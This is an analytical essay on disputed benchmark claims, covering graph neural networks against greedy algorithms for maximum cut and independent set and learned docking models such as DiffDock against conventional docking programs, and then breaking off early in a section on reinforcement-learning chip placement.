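Neural networks learn by following slopes, but a score computed from variables that can only be 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. Schuetz and colleagues therefore replaced each xᵢ with a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, which gives a smooth loss. The slope for a node is −1 plus twice the sum of its neighbours' values. If every pᵢ starts at 0.5, the slope is 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and E, and 0 for C. Moving downhill therefore lowers A's value fastest, followed by B's. Once both are near 0, the slopes for C, D and E are close to −1, and their values climb towards 1.

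The network has two layers and produces all the pᵢ together, using trained weights that all the nodes share. It needs no solved examples, but it has to train from scratch on every new graph. At the end, a program rounds each pᵢ to 0 or 1 and removes a node wherever two neighbours are both in the set. For maximum cut, only the score changes. Each edge contributes 2xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ − xⱼ, which is −1 if the split cuts the edge and 0 otherwise. The method's main attraction is that it works for any problem that researchers can write in this form.

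### The claim and the tests behind it

Schuetz and colleagues concluded in their abstract that the network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers", and that it can scale beyond the state of the art to problems with millions of variables. Most of their test graphs were random regular graphs, in which nodes are connected at random but all have the same degree (here 3 or 5). They averaged their results over 20 graphs at each size.

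| Problem and graphs | Nodes | Comparison | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, random regular | up to a few hundred | Goemans–Williamson algorithm | about equal, and faster from about 100 nodes |
| Cut, random regular | 10,000 to 1 million | theoretical estimate of the best cut | at least about 90% of the estimate |
| Independent set, random regular | up to a few hundred | Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm | equal or better |
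| Independent set, random regular | 10,000 to 1 million | theoretical upper bound | 91% (degree 3) and 88% (degree 5) |
| Cut, seven Gset graphs | 800 to 10,000 | published results of four solvers | 1 to 2% below the best cut on every graph |

The paper therefore includes no runs of any other solver at the sizes that made it notable. Goemans–Williamson is also an odd choice for a speed comparison, because researchers value it for its guarantee of at least 87.8% of the best cut on any graph, and its running time grew roughly as n^3.5 in these tests.

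On the Gset graphs, a public test collection, the comparison methods were stronger. Two of them, Breakout Local Search and a tabu search, found larger cuts than the network on all seven graphs. The network beat the other two, a semidefinite-programming solver and an earlier graph network, on four graphs. On G49, the best cut contains all 6,000 edges. A program can find such a cut by walking through the graph and putting neighboring nodes in opposite groups, but the network cut only 5,918 edges.

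In the paper's conclusion, Schuetz and colleagues wrote more mildly that the approach "can compete with" special-purpose solvers, and called for systematic tests against the best ones.

### Two comments on the paper

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran a degree-based greedy algorithm on the same types of random regular graph. The algorithm found larger independent sets at both degrees, by 6% at degree 5. On million-node graphs, it ran on a laptop more than 10,000 times faster than Schuetz and colleagues had reported for their network. Its running time grew as n^1.15, where n is the number of nodes, compared with n^1.7 for the network. A graph ten times larger therefore takes about 14 times as long with the greedy algorithm and 50 times as long with the network.

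Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi consider the degree-based greedy algorithm a minimum standard, and better methods exist. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a solution and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. It reached 98.4% of the upper bound at degree 3, where the true optimum is about 99.0% according to statistical physics. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi inferred that these graphs are easy and proposed harder tests on random regular graphs with degrees above 16.

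Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, examined maximum cut on graphs of degree 3. The graph neural network did barely better than his simplest greedy search, which moved one node at a time to the other group whenever that improved the cut and stopped when no such move remained. When he let the search continue for another 5n moves, always moving one of the worst-placed nodes, it came within about 6% of the optimum, while the network was more than 15% away.

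These percentages refer to energy, which is the number of uncut edges minus the number of cut edges. A graph of degree 3 has 1.5 edges per node, so a cut of γ edges per node has an energy of 1.5 − 2γ per node. The network cut about 1.28 edges per node, which gives −1.06. If that is 15% short of the optimum, the optimum is about −1.25, or 1.37 cut edges per node. Measured in cut edges, the network is then only 7% short. Boettcher prefers energy because a random split scores zero on it. A random split cuts more than half as many edges as the best split.

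### The replies

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber answered both comments in 2023. In their reply to Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, they argued that independent sets on sparse random graphs are a special case in which anyone would expect greedy algorithms to do well. They added that researchers can nearly always design a better heuristic for one problem on one kind of graph, whereas the neural network handles many problems without redesign. Real-world networks also have hubs and other structure that random regular graphs lack, so, they said, harder random graphs would not necessarily make a more useful test. They also wrote that in their later work on graph colouring, a related neural network could beat greedy methods, particularly on dense graphs.

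They also improved the results by switching the network's layers to GraphSAGE, another standard type, and raising the penalty P to 10. This brought the independent sets at degree 3 to 94.7% of the upper bound, matching the degree-based greedy algorithm, though a small gap remained at degree 5. In their *Reply to* Boettcher, they reported that GraphSAGE raised the cut from 1.28 to 1.337 edges per node. They accepted that his extended search was still about 2% better on these graphs.

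Most of the running time that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had criticized came from a slow check for neighbouring nodes in the output. With a faster check, the network's time grew only as n^0.8. This is a real correction to how the time grows, but the network started out far slower than greedy. Greedy's exponent is 1.15, so the network's speed relative to greedy improves by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in size. The network's exponent can't stay below 1 as graphs grow, because any method has to read every node. The low value probably means that the smaller graphs left part of the GPU idle.

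The argument about density matters most because it could limit the critics' finding to a small part of the field. In the replies, Schuetz and colleagues described Gset as dense, but the seven graphs they used contain between 0.02% and 1.5% of all possible edges. The largest has an average degree of 2, lower than that of any random regular graph in the dispute. The colouring results in the replies are better evidence, but they concern a different problem.

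Schuetz and colleagues also wrote, "We do not claim to outperform all heuristics." Strictly speaking, they never had, since the original sentence contains no "all" and the network did beat some existing solvers. But the sentence doesn't name those solvers or mention the two that won on every Gset graph, and readers tend to take an unqualified plural such as "existing solvers" to mean nearly all of them. The claim about scale is harder to defend, because greedy algorithms handle a million nodes on a laptop. It holds only if "the state of the art" means other general-purpose solvers.

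Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi overstated their result too. They tested one network on one problem at two degrees, yet their title refers to "modern graph neural networks" and "combinatorial optimization problems". The retuned network's tie at degree 3 is an exception to the title's claim. They also concluded that neural optimizers cannot compete on hard problems, although they had just argued that their own test graphs were easy. Boettcher's title refers more carefully to "a graph neural network heuristic".

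### A limit on looking only at the neighbourhood

Gamarnik (2023) addressed the dispute theoretically in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*. In a graph neural network with R layers, information travels at most R edges, so the decision about a node depends only on nodes within R steps. With two layers and a graph of degree 3, each decision depends on at most ten nodes, even if the graph has a million.

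For random regular graphs of high degree d, the largest independent set has about 2n · ln(d)/d nodes. Mathematicians had already proved that algorithms limited to a fixed neighbourhood find at most half as many, and Gamarnik, who sided with the critics, applied this result to graph networks. The obstacle is the overlap gap property, which means that any two sufficiently large independent sets share either many nodes or few, never an intermediate number. A local algorithm's output changes gradually as its random inputs do. If it could find such large sets, a series of small input changes would lead from one set to a very different one, and some set along the way would share an intermediate number of nodes with the first. Greedy algorithms already find about half the maximum, which leaves little room for a graph network to do better.

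The theorem assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the graph, and that both the graph and its degree are very large. Nobody has proved the property for degrees as low as 5, where the networks in the dispute got far more than half of the optimum. For cuts, Gamarnik's barrier applies to certain hypergraphs, whose edges join four or more nodes, and probably not to ordinary graphs, so it doesn't explain Boettcher's result. The argument also assumes that the update rules are fixed in advance, whereas Schuetz and colleagues trained their weights on the whole graph they were solving. Gamarnik left open whether a better network could beat the degree-based greedy algorithm at a fixed degree.

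The halfway mark is also a poor guide at practical sizes. For 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 100, the formula n · ln(d)/d gives 46. In a later benchmark, degree-based greedy found sets of about 61 nodes on random graphs of that kind.

### Newer networks and harder problems

That benchmark comes from Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), published in a journal in April 2026. *Unrealized Expectations* compares four learned methods, three of them newer than the 2022 network, and two other GPU methods with degree-based greedy and ReduMIS. ReduMIS is a specialized independent-set solver that shrinks the graph with exact rules and then improves a set by swapping nodes in and out. In most settings, the learned methods had the advantage of training on 4,000 graphs of the same size and density as the test graphs. They had up to 96 hours on A100 GPUs, including training, whereas the classical methods had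 up to 24 hours on a single processor thread.

The table gives average set sizes over eight random graphs of 1,000 nodes. LwD learns by trial and error, and DIFUSCO is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it into a solution.

| Average degree | Degree-based greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 303.9 |
| 30 | 151.0 | 163.8 | 158.4 | 143.8 |
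| 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 |
| 300 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 19.1 | 20.9 |

LwD beat greedy at the three lower degrees, so the title of the 2022 comment doesn't hold for learned methods in general. At degree 300, LwD did not finish training in time. ReduMIS beat every learned method in this table and in nearly all the other tests, and its lead mostly grew with density. That counts against the idea that dense graphs favour neural networks, at least for independent sets. On two collections of real networks, most methods, including greedy, found sets of about the same size.

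Wu and colleagues also looked at which nodes LTFT, one of the learned methods, picked. On most of the denser random graphs, it chose a node of the lowest available degree in more than 85% of its steps, so it had largely learned the greedy rule.

The benchmark measured solution quality under generous time limits. Someone who needs an answer within a second from an already trained network would need a different test.

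Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, took up the call for harder tests in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They used two other problems, K-SAT and q-colouring. In K-SAT, a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving K variables. In q-colouring, it gives each node one of q colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Random problems of both kinds become harder as the number of constraints approaches the point where solutions disappear, so the team could control the difficulty.

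They scored each method by the share of problems it solved, out of those that at least one method could solve. These are the percentages for up to 256 variables:

| Problem | Best graph network | Simulated annealing | Focused Metropolis search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 4-SAT | 67 | 83 | 95 |
| 3-colouring | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| 5-colouring | 69 | 75 | 81 |

The best network for colouring was a variant of the one Schuetz and colleagues designed. It beat simulated annealing with three colours and lost with five, so a paper that tested only three colours could have reported a win over a respected classical method. On graphs of 1,024 nodes with three colours, the network took about 61 seconds on a GPU and simulated annealing took 66 seconds on one processor. Focused Metropolis search, a local search that changes only variables involved in a broken constraint, took 0.006 seconds.

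Skenderi and colleagues let the networks run for more steps on larger problems, so Gamarnik's theorem does not apply to them. The networks still fell further behind as problems grew. But the tuning may have been unequal. The team searched by hand for a good noise setting for focused search on colouring, and wrote that they had not worried excessively about tuning the networks. Their colouring graphs were also sparse, so they did not test what Schuetz and colleagues had said about dense graphs.

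### Where learned methods win

Two papers from September 2026 report beating strong comparators. *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization* (George and Cantwell, 2026) returns to maximum cut on random graphs of degree 3. An ordinary network with few layers did worse than a simple method based on a single eigenvector. George and Cantwell then built a 256-layer network that, before training, reproduces min-sum, an algorithm from statistical physics in which neighbouring nodes exchange estimates. On graphs of 8,192 nodes, the trained network reached an energy of −1.267 per node, compared with −1.263 for simulated annealing in roughly the same running time. The GraphSAGE version from the reply to Boettcher had reached about −1.17.

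The network's lead is tiny and depends on the time limit. When George and Cantwell let the annealing time grow as n · log n instead of n, annealing won. It also won on Watts–Strogatz graphs, which contain many triangles, by 1.130 to 1.075 (with the minus signs dropped). Min-sum is exact only on graphs without loops, and the network inherited some of that weakness. George and Cantwell did not count the training time and saw no compelling reason yet to use such networks in practice. They also tested three older learned methods, with code adapted from *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024). Only one found good cuts, and it took more than 500 times as long as annealing.

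The other win is on dense graphs, as Schuetz and colleagues would have expected. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set*, trained two networks to shrink a graph, then used a conventional search to make the final choice of nodes. On random graphs of 1,000 and 2,000 nodes with 35% of all possible edges, their method found larger sets on average than every method they compared it with, including ReduMIS. ReduMIS probably loses its advantage here because its shrinking rules can remove little from a dense graph. Chen and Li trained their networks only on graphs of this density, but they report that the method also works well at other densities and on other families of graphs.

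Chen and Li's headline speedup of 189 times is less informative because it compares their heuristic with an exact solver, which also proves that no larger set exists.

Some other recent wins are over less specialized solvers. In *Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers*, a 2026 paper on constraint optimization, two learned methods found independent sets averaging 44.9 and 42.2 nodes on random graphs of 700 to 800 nodes. OR-Tools, a general-purpose optimization package, averaged 42.0 in two minutes. These results show that the learned methods beat OR-Tools in this test, but they don't establish a lead over a solver built for independent sets.

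### Two scope statements

The experiments of Schuetz and colleagues would support this:

> We trained a two-layer graph network separately on each test graph. On random graphs of degree 3 and 5 with up to a few hundred nodes, it matched the Goemans–Williamson algorithm on maximum cut and matched or beat the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm on maximum independent set. On graphs of 10,000 to 1 million nodes, we ran only the network. Its cuts were at least about 90% of a theoretical estimate of the optimum, and its independent sets were 91% (degree 3) and 88% (degree 5) of an upper bound. On seven Gset graphs, its cuts were 1 to 2% smaller than the best published ones, and two of the four published solvers did better on every graph. We did not test greedy algorithms.

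The two comments would support this:

> On random graphs of degree 3 and 5, a degree-based greedy algorithm found larger independent sets than the two-layer network of Schuetz and colleagues, by 6% at degree 5. With a million nodes, the greedy algorithm on a laptop was more than 10,000 times faster than the network's published run, whose time included a slow check of the output. For maximum cut at degree 3, a greedy local search came within about 6% of the optimal energy, while the network was more than 15% away. We compared against only one network, with its published settings, and only on sparse graphs that are probably easy.

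## Deep learning against docking programs for predicting how drugs bind

Comparisons of docking methods are harder to interpret than those in the dispute over graph problems. Every method in that dispute received the same graph, but only some docking methods are given the approximate location on the protein where the drug binds.

Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a protein and change what it does. Docking means predicting a ligand's pose, which is its position and orientation on the protein and the angles of its rotatable bonds. Drug designers use predicted poses to pick candidates from large libraries of molecules or to decide how to modify a molecule they already have.

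A conventional docking program combines a scoring function, which estimates how well a pose fits, with a search procedure, which moves, turns and twists the ligand to find the pose with the best score. AutoDock Vina, Glide and Gold all work this way. GNINA, which is derived from Vina, uses a neural network for part of the scoring, so conventional and learned methods overlap.

To test a method, researchers take a complex (a protein with its ligand attached) whose structure they know from crystallography. They remove the ligand, dock it again and measure the root-mean-square deviation:

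RMSD = √[ (1/n) · Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² ]

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, yᵢ is its true position, and n is the number of non-hydrogen atoms. By convention, a pose is correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The top-1 success rate is the share of cases in which the highest-ranked pose is correct, and the top-5 rate is the share in which at least one of the five highest-ranked poses is correct.

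A pose can meet the RMSD threshold even with a whole group of atoms in the wrong place. Suppose a method places 16 atoms of a 20-atom ligand perfectly and the other four 4 Å from their correct positions. The RMSD is √(4 · 16 / 20), or about 1.8 Å, so the pose counts as correct.

### Searching a pocket or a whole protein

A ligand usually binds in one hollow of the protein, called the binding pocket. In known-pocket docking, the user tells the program where the pocket is, while in blind docking the program searches the whole protein.

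Conventional docking programs can search either a known pocket or the whole protein (blind docking), but their developers built them mainly for known pockets. *DSDP* (2023), a paper on faster blind docking, notes that users generally supply the pocket, which they know from crystal structures of the same protein with a ligand attached. Blind docking is useful when no such structure exists.

A docking program that starts from the known pocket has much less left to find. In *Infinite Physical Monkey*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put ligands at the centre of the pocket and turned them at random. A single random pose was within 2 Å of the true one in only 1.6% of cases, but at least one of 50 random poses was that close in 45% of cases, and at least one of 2,000 in 75%. Drug designers couldn't use this as a docking method, because it has no way to pick out the right pose.

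### DiffDock's claim

*DiffDock* (Corso, Stärk and colleagues, 2022) introduced a diffusion model for blind docking. The model refines random poses over many small steps, each of which shifts the ligand, rotates it and twists its rotatable bonds. For a ligand with m rotatable bonds, each step adjusts m + 6 numbers. The model generates 10 or 40 poses, and a second network selects the one with the highest predicted probability of being within 2 Å of the correct pose.

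The team trained DiffDock on about 17,000 complexes from PDBBind, a public collection, all published before 2019. They tested it on 363 complexes from 2019 onwards. These are some of their results for blind docking:

| Method | Top-1 success | Average time per complex |
|---|---|---|
| Glide | 21.8% | 1,405 s (CPU only) |
| GNINA | 22.9% | 127 s |
| TankBind (learned) | 20.4% | 0.7 s |
| GNINA, in a pocket found by a learned method | 28.8% | 127 s |
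| DiffDock, 10 poses | 35.0% | 10 s |
| DiffDock, 40 poses | 38.2% | 40 s |

According to the abstract, DiffDock has a 38% success rate on PDBBind, "significantly outperforming the previous state-of-the-art of traditional docking (23%)". The introduction and the results table specify blind docking, but the word "blind" doesn't appear in the abstract. The abstract also leaves out GNINA's 28.8% success rate with a pocket finder, a result that cuts DiffDock's lead from 15 points to 9. Corso and colleagues tested that combination because they knew conventional programs work best when they start from a pocket. A chemist who read only the abstract could easily mistake 23% for the normal success rate of docking software, which is closer to 60 to 80% when the ligand is docked back into a known pocket.

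DiffDock's lead also depends on the 2 Å threshold. *Modeling Molecular Structures with Intrinsic Diffusion Models* (2023), which reports the same results, adds in a footnote that Glide does better below 1 Å.

### Supplying the pocket

In *Do Deep Learning Models Really Outperform Traditional Approaches in Molecular Docking?*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2023) objected that most users don't need blind docking and that conventional programs weren't designed for it. They split the task into finding the pocket and docking within it, to compare the methods on each part.

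In a rerun, DiffDock succeeded in 36.6% of cases. When DiffDock only located the pocket and Uni-Dock, a conventional program that runs on GPUs, did the docking, the success rate was 38.9%. When given the true pocket, Uni-Dock succeeded in 51.1% of cases.

The 38.9% is the fairest of these figures for comparing docking skill, because Uni-Dock's only information about the pocket came from DiffDock. Uni-Dock's lead of 2.3 points is too small to be strong evidence that it docks better. The 38.9% is also about three quarters of Uni-Dock's result with the true pocket, which suggests that DiffDock usually finds the right one. Yu and colleagues concluded that learned models are good at finding pockets and that conventional programs are better at docking in them.

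The 51.1% figure is more relevant in practice, because a chemist who knows the pocket would rather have a program that can use it. But DiffDock had no way to use the pocket's location, so the result doesn't show which method is better given the same inputs. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on Uni-Dock, so they had an interest in the outcome.

Some learned methods were already competitive on accuracy when given the pocket. *Infinite Physical Monkey* lists the learned model LigPose at 74.7% and the docking program Glide at 66.8%. Yu and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to the models they tested, not to deep learning in general.

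### Requiring physically possible poses

A pose can be within 2 Å of the truth and still be impossible, for instance because two atoms overlap or a flat ring is bent. Conventional programs mostly avoid such poses, since they keep bond lengths fixed and penalize collisions with the protein. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, wrote a set of automatic checks for these errors. A pose passes only if it meets every condition, including these:

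- the ligand has the same bonds and the same left- or right-handed arrangement of atoms as the real molecule
- bond lengths and angles are within about 25% of the normal range
- aromatic rings are flat to within 0.25 Å
- no more than 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps with the protein

The study tested five learned methods and two conventional programs on the Astex Diverse set, a standard test set of 85 protein-ligand complexes. More than half of these complexes were also in the collection that supplied the learned methods' training data. The study then repeated the test on 308 complexes released from 2021 onwards that were not in any of the learned methods' training data.

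| Test | DiffDock | Gold | Vina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astex, within 2 Å | 72% | 67% | 58% |
| Astex, within 2 Å and physically possible | 47% | 64% | 56% |
| Newer complexes, within 2 Å and physically possible | 12% | 55% | 58% |

On the Astex set, the checks lowered DiffDock's score by 25 points and the conventional programs' scores by only two or three, which reversed the ranking. Other learned methods lost far more. TankBind's score fell from 59% to 5.9%, mostly because it did not account for the handedness of molecules.

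Many of these errors can be repaired. When Buttenschoen and colleagues used a physics model to adjust each ligand to lower its energy, many more of the learned methods' poses passed the checks. DiffDock still did worse than Gold and Vina on the newer complexes, so impossible geometry was only part of its problem there.

Part of the conventional programs' advantage came from their inputs. DiffDock searched the entire protein, while Gold searched a sphere with a radius of 25 Å around the true ligand and Vina a cube with sides of 25 Å. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose these regions, which are larger than usual, to make the comparison with blind methods more even, but they still rule out most wrong pockets on a large protein. This difference in inputs affects the gap between 12% and 55%, but not the fall from 72% to 47%, which compares DiffDock with itself on the same complexes.

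The paper's title is also too broad. It says that "AI-based docking methods" fail to generate physically valid poses, but DiffDock produced poses that were both accurate and valid for nearly half of the Astex set. The abstract is more precise because it names the five methods and says that none "yet" outperforms the classical tools.

### A full conventional workflow

Jain, Cleves and Walters (2024), in *Deep-Learning Based Docking Methods*, reused DiffDock's test set but kept only the 290 of 363 complexes that passed an automatic quality check. DiffDock's top-1 rate on these is 45%, somewhat higher than on the full set, so the selection didn't put it at a disadvantage.

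When given the binding pocket, Surflex-Dock succeeded in 68% of cases and Glide in 67%. Glide had scored 21.8% in the DiffDock paper, where it had to search whole proteins. The two Glide tests used slightly different sets of complexes and different preparation steps, but supplying the pocket must account for most of the difference. For the top five poses, Surflex-Dock reached 81%, Glide 73% and DiffDock 51%.

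Jain and Cleves work for the company that makes Surflex-Dock, and developers can be expected to get the best results from their own program. That concern applies less to Glide, a competitor's product that did almost equally well. Vina's lead over DiffDock is less clear. One passage puts it at 20 to 25 points, while another gives Vina's top-1 rate as roughly 47%, only two points above DiffDock's. The larger lead fits only the top-5 results, where Vina reached 73%.

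Jain and colleagues also ran Surflex-Dock without specifying the binding pocket. The program found up to ten candidate pockets on each protein, docked the ligand into all of them and kept the best-scoring poses. DiffDock performs the same task, but its original paper compared it with docking programs that were less well prepared. In this comparison, the two methods had about the same top-1 success rate at 2 Å. Surflex-Dock led by about 10 percentage points for the top five poses, and by 15 to 20 points at a stricter threshold of 1 Å.

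The 15-point lead in DiffDock's abstract disappears, even for blind docking, when the conventional program has a good pocket finder. But the two methods tied on the usual measure, so the critics' conclusion that Surflex-Dock "also performed much better" with an unknown pocket is too strong for that measure.

### Overlap with the training data

DiffDock's developers split their data by date so that the model couldn't train on its test complexes. But researchers repeatedly study the same proteins, and chemists often design a new ligand by changing a few atoms of an old one. A complex from 2019 can therefore be nearly identical to one from 2017. For one test complex, HIV protease with an inhibitor, Jain and colleagues found 159 training complexes with a very similar pocket, some with ligands that differed from the test ligand by only a few atoms.

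They counted a test complex as having a near neighbour if some training complex had both a similar ligand and a similar pocket. DiffDock's results differed greatly between the two groups:

| Test complexes | Number | DiffDock top-1 | DiffDock top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near neighbour in the training data | 191 | 57% | 65% |
| No near neighbour found | 99 | 21% | 28% |
| All | 290 | 45% | 51% |

For 24 of the 191, where the ligands were especially similar, DiffDock succeeded more than 90% of the time.

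The 36-point gap, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 47 points, is far too large to be chance. But the complexes without near neighbours might be harder for any method, and Jain and colleagues didn't report separate results on them for Surflex-Dock or Glide. Buttenschoen and colleagues tested both kinds of method on newer complexes, which they sorted by how closely the protein's sequence matched anything in PDBBind. Gold and Vina did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar proteins, while the learned methods got worse as the proteins became less familiar. Below 30% similarity, the learned methods produced almost no poses that were both accurate and valid.

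*DeltaDock* (2024) reports a similar comparison for blind docking. On all 363 test complexes, DiffDock scored 36.0% and Glide 21.8%. On the 142 unseen complexes among them, DiffDock fell to 17.2%, while Glide hardly changed, at 19.6%. That difference is only about three complexes, so neither method has a real lead on the unseen complexes.

Jain and colleagues describe what DiffDock learned as "a type of table-lookup", which they say rules out any meaningful application. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, since DiffDock still predicted 21% of the unfamiliar cases correctly without being given the pocket. It is also debatable whether success on cases similar to the training data has any practical value. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that new drug candidates often resemble earlier ones. But they argue that the pose of a slightly modified ligand is usually easy to predict, and that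 a method that relies on similar examples will fail on the difficult exceptions, where a small change makes the ligand bind differently. They recommend training on the oldest 25% of the data and testing on the remaining 75%, instead of the 98% and 2% used for DiffDock.

### What DiffDock's developers changed

Three of DiffDock's five authors accepted much of the criticism about overlap before Jain and colleagues published theirs. In *Deep Confident Steps to New Pockets*, Corso, Deng and colleagues (2024) wrote that existing learned docking models generalize very weakly and that the usual benchmarks don't show this. They built a benchmark, DockGen, which classifies proteins by the part that binds the ligand, and released an improved model, DiffDock-L. Jain and colleagues, who had already finished their analysis, added a note that it covers only the original DiffDock.

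*DiffDock-Pocket* (2023) addressed the other main complaint by letting the user specify the binding pocket. The paper cites Yu and colleagues and calls the inability to use a known pocket one of the most significant limitations of learned docking methods.

Later papers still used DiffDock's original comparison. In *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning for Molecular Docking*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed to outperform traditional docking. They specified blind docking, but took their figure for Glide, a weak comparator from 2022, from the DiffDock paper without running the program again. *Benchmarking Single-Pose Docking, Consensus Rescoring, and Supervised ML on the LIT-PCBA Library* (2026) repeated that DiffDock had outperformed traditional docking by 38% to about 23%, and then described the problem of training overlap.

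DiffDock can become a weak baseline if researchers install it carelessly. Blopig's *Featurisation is Key* (2025) describes a test on 428 PoseBusters complexes in which DiffDock's success rate, judged on accuracy alone, fell from 50.9% to 23.7%. The only change was a newer version of RDKit, a chemistry library that DiffDock uses to prepare its input. The old version had set one property of every atom to zero, so DiffDock was trained only on zeros for that property. The new version supplied the real values, and setting them back to zero restored the rate to 50.3%. A team whose model only matched a working DiffDock could have compared it with the broken installation and claimed to double DiffDock's performance.

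### Co-folding models

The strongest learned competitors are now co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. A docking program needs a three-dimensional structure of the protein, whereas a co-folding model predicts the shape of the whole complex at once from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Co-folding models are normally given neither the protein's shape nor the location of the binding pocket, so they have less information than conventional docking programs.

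These models have changed the overall ranking. *PoseX* compares 23 methods, including Glide, DiffDock and AlphaFold 3, on 718 self-docking and 1,312 cross-docking cases. Self-docking puts a ligand back into the protein structure it came from, which already has the right shape to hold it. Cross-docking uses a protein structure from a complex with a different ligand, so the pocket may fit badly. The learned methods consistently had higher overall success rates than the physics-based ones. A relaxation step, which adjusts the pose to lower its energy, could also greatly reduce most of their collisions between atoms.

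The cross-docking result is the more important of the two. Jain and colleagues pointed out that self-docking, which they had used themselves, hasn't been an important problem for more than a decade. Drug designers need the pose of a new ligand in a protein structure that was solved without it.

A second benchmark, PoseBench, had similar results. Morehead and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025, and co-folding models generally came out ahead across four datasets, according to *Molecular Docking and AI*, a summary by the software vendor SandboxAQ. The statement that no learned method outperforms conventional docking was accurate for the five methods that PoseBusters tested in 2023, but it is now out of date because learned methods lead in overall success, including on the harder cross-docking task.

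That lead may still depend on familiar complexes. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on complexes altered computationally in ways that should disrupt the known interactions between ligand and protein. According to a reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2025), the models often produced physically impossible poses that resembled those in their training data. A model that had learned why the ligand binds should have changed its prediction. This is good evidence of memorization, but the study doesn't measure how often the models fail on the new targets a drug company would work on, because those differ from deliberately disrupted complexes.

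An overall success rate can hide such a weakness, because it depends on how many of the test complexes resemble the training data. DiffDock's 45% combined a 57% success rate on familiar complexes, which made up two-thirds of the test set, with 21% on unfamiliar ones. If only one-third of the complexes had been familiar, the overall rate would have been about 33%. Anyone comparing a co-folding model with Glide for an unusual protein would need a separate success rate for unfamiliar complexes.

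Buttenschön (2025) wrote in *Deep learning-based protein–ligand docking* that learned docking had yet to match the breakthrough in protein structure prediction. This is compatible with the PoseX result, because a method can beat existing docking programs and still fall well short of AlphaFold's achievement.

### DiffDock's claim under each condition

The table compares the original DiffDock with conventional programs under different conditions. All figures are top-1 success rates at 2 Å. "Region" means the conventional programs searched a 25 Å region around the true ligand; DiffDock always searched without a given pocket.

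| Pocket given to conventional programs | Validity check | Test complexes | DiffDock | Conventional programs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 363, mostly familiar | 38.2% | GNINA 22.9%, or 28.8% with a pocket finder | Corso and colleagues |
| No | No | 290, mostly familiar | 45% | Surflex-Dock about equal | Jain and colleagues |
| No | No | 142, unseen | 17.2% | Glide 19.6% | *DeltaDock* |
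| Yes | No | 290, mostly familiar | 45% | Surflex-Dock 68%, Glide 67% | Jain and colleagues |
| Region | No | Astex, largely in the training data | 72% | Gold 67%, Vina 58% | Buttenschoen and colleagues |
| Region | Yes | Astex, largely in the training data | 47% | Gold 64%, Vina 56% | Buttenschoen and colleagues |
| Region | Yes | 308, released from 2021 | 12% | Gold 55%, Vina 58% | Buttenschoen and colleagues |

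On the 308 newer complexes, Gold and Vina were also ahead without the validity check. Buttenschoen and colleagues gave both programs a region to search in every run, so their tests don't cover a blind search with the check applied.

DiffDock has a clear lead in only two rows. In one, the conventional programs searched whole proteins without a good pocket finder, and in the other, many of the test complexes were in its training data. The original experiment, together with the later analysis of overlap, would support this:

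> We trained DiffDock on about 17,000 protein–ligand complexes published before 2019 and tested it on 363 later ones. Each method received the protein's crystal structure but not the location of the binding pocket. DiffDock's top-ranked pose was within 2 Å of the true one in 38.2% of cases, compared with 22.9% for GNINA and 21.8% for Glide. GNINA reached 28.8% when a learned method first located the pocket. We did not test any program with the true pocket supplied, which is how chemists normally use Glide and GNINA. We did not require poses to be physically possible. Of the 290 test complexes checked, about two-thirds closely resembled a training complex. DiffDock succeeded in 57% of those and 21% of the rest.

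## Reinforcement learning against human designers and commercial tools in chip layout

Nearly all the original test designs in the chip-layout dispute belong to Google and are confidential, so critics have had to test the method on other designs. By contrast, anyone who doubted DiffDock's results could download the same protein structures and rerun the test.

Engineers divide a computer chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires, so a bad macro placement is hard to fix later. Long wires use more power and delay signals. Too many wires in one area cause congestion, which means there isn't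 enough room to route them.

Engineers measure timing by negative slack, the amount by which a signal arrives too late. Worst negative slack is the largest of these amounts, and total negative slack is their sum. Power, area, wirelength and congestion matter too, and improving one often makes another worse.

### A fast substitute for final quality

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The natural reward would be the quality of the finished layout. But commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and the program needs tens of thousands of attempts. The team therefore used a proxy cost, a rough estimate that a computer can calculate quickly:

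proxy cost = wirelength + λ · congestion + γ · density

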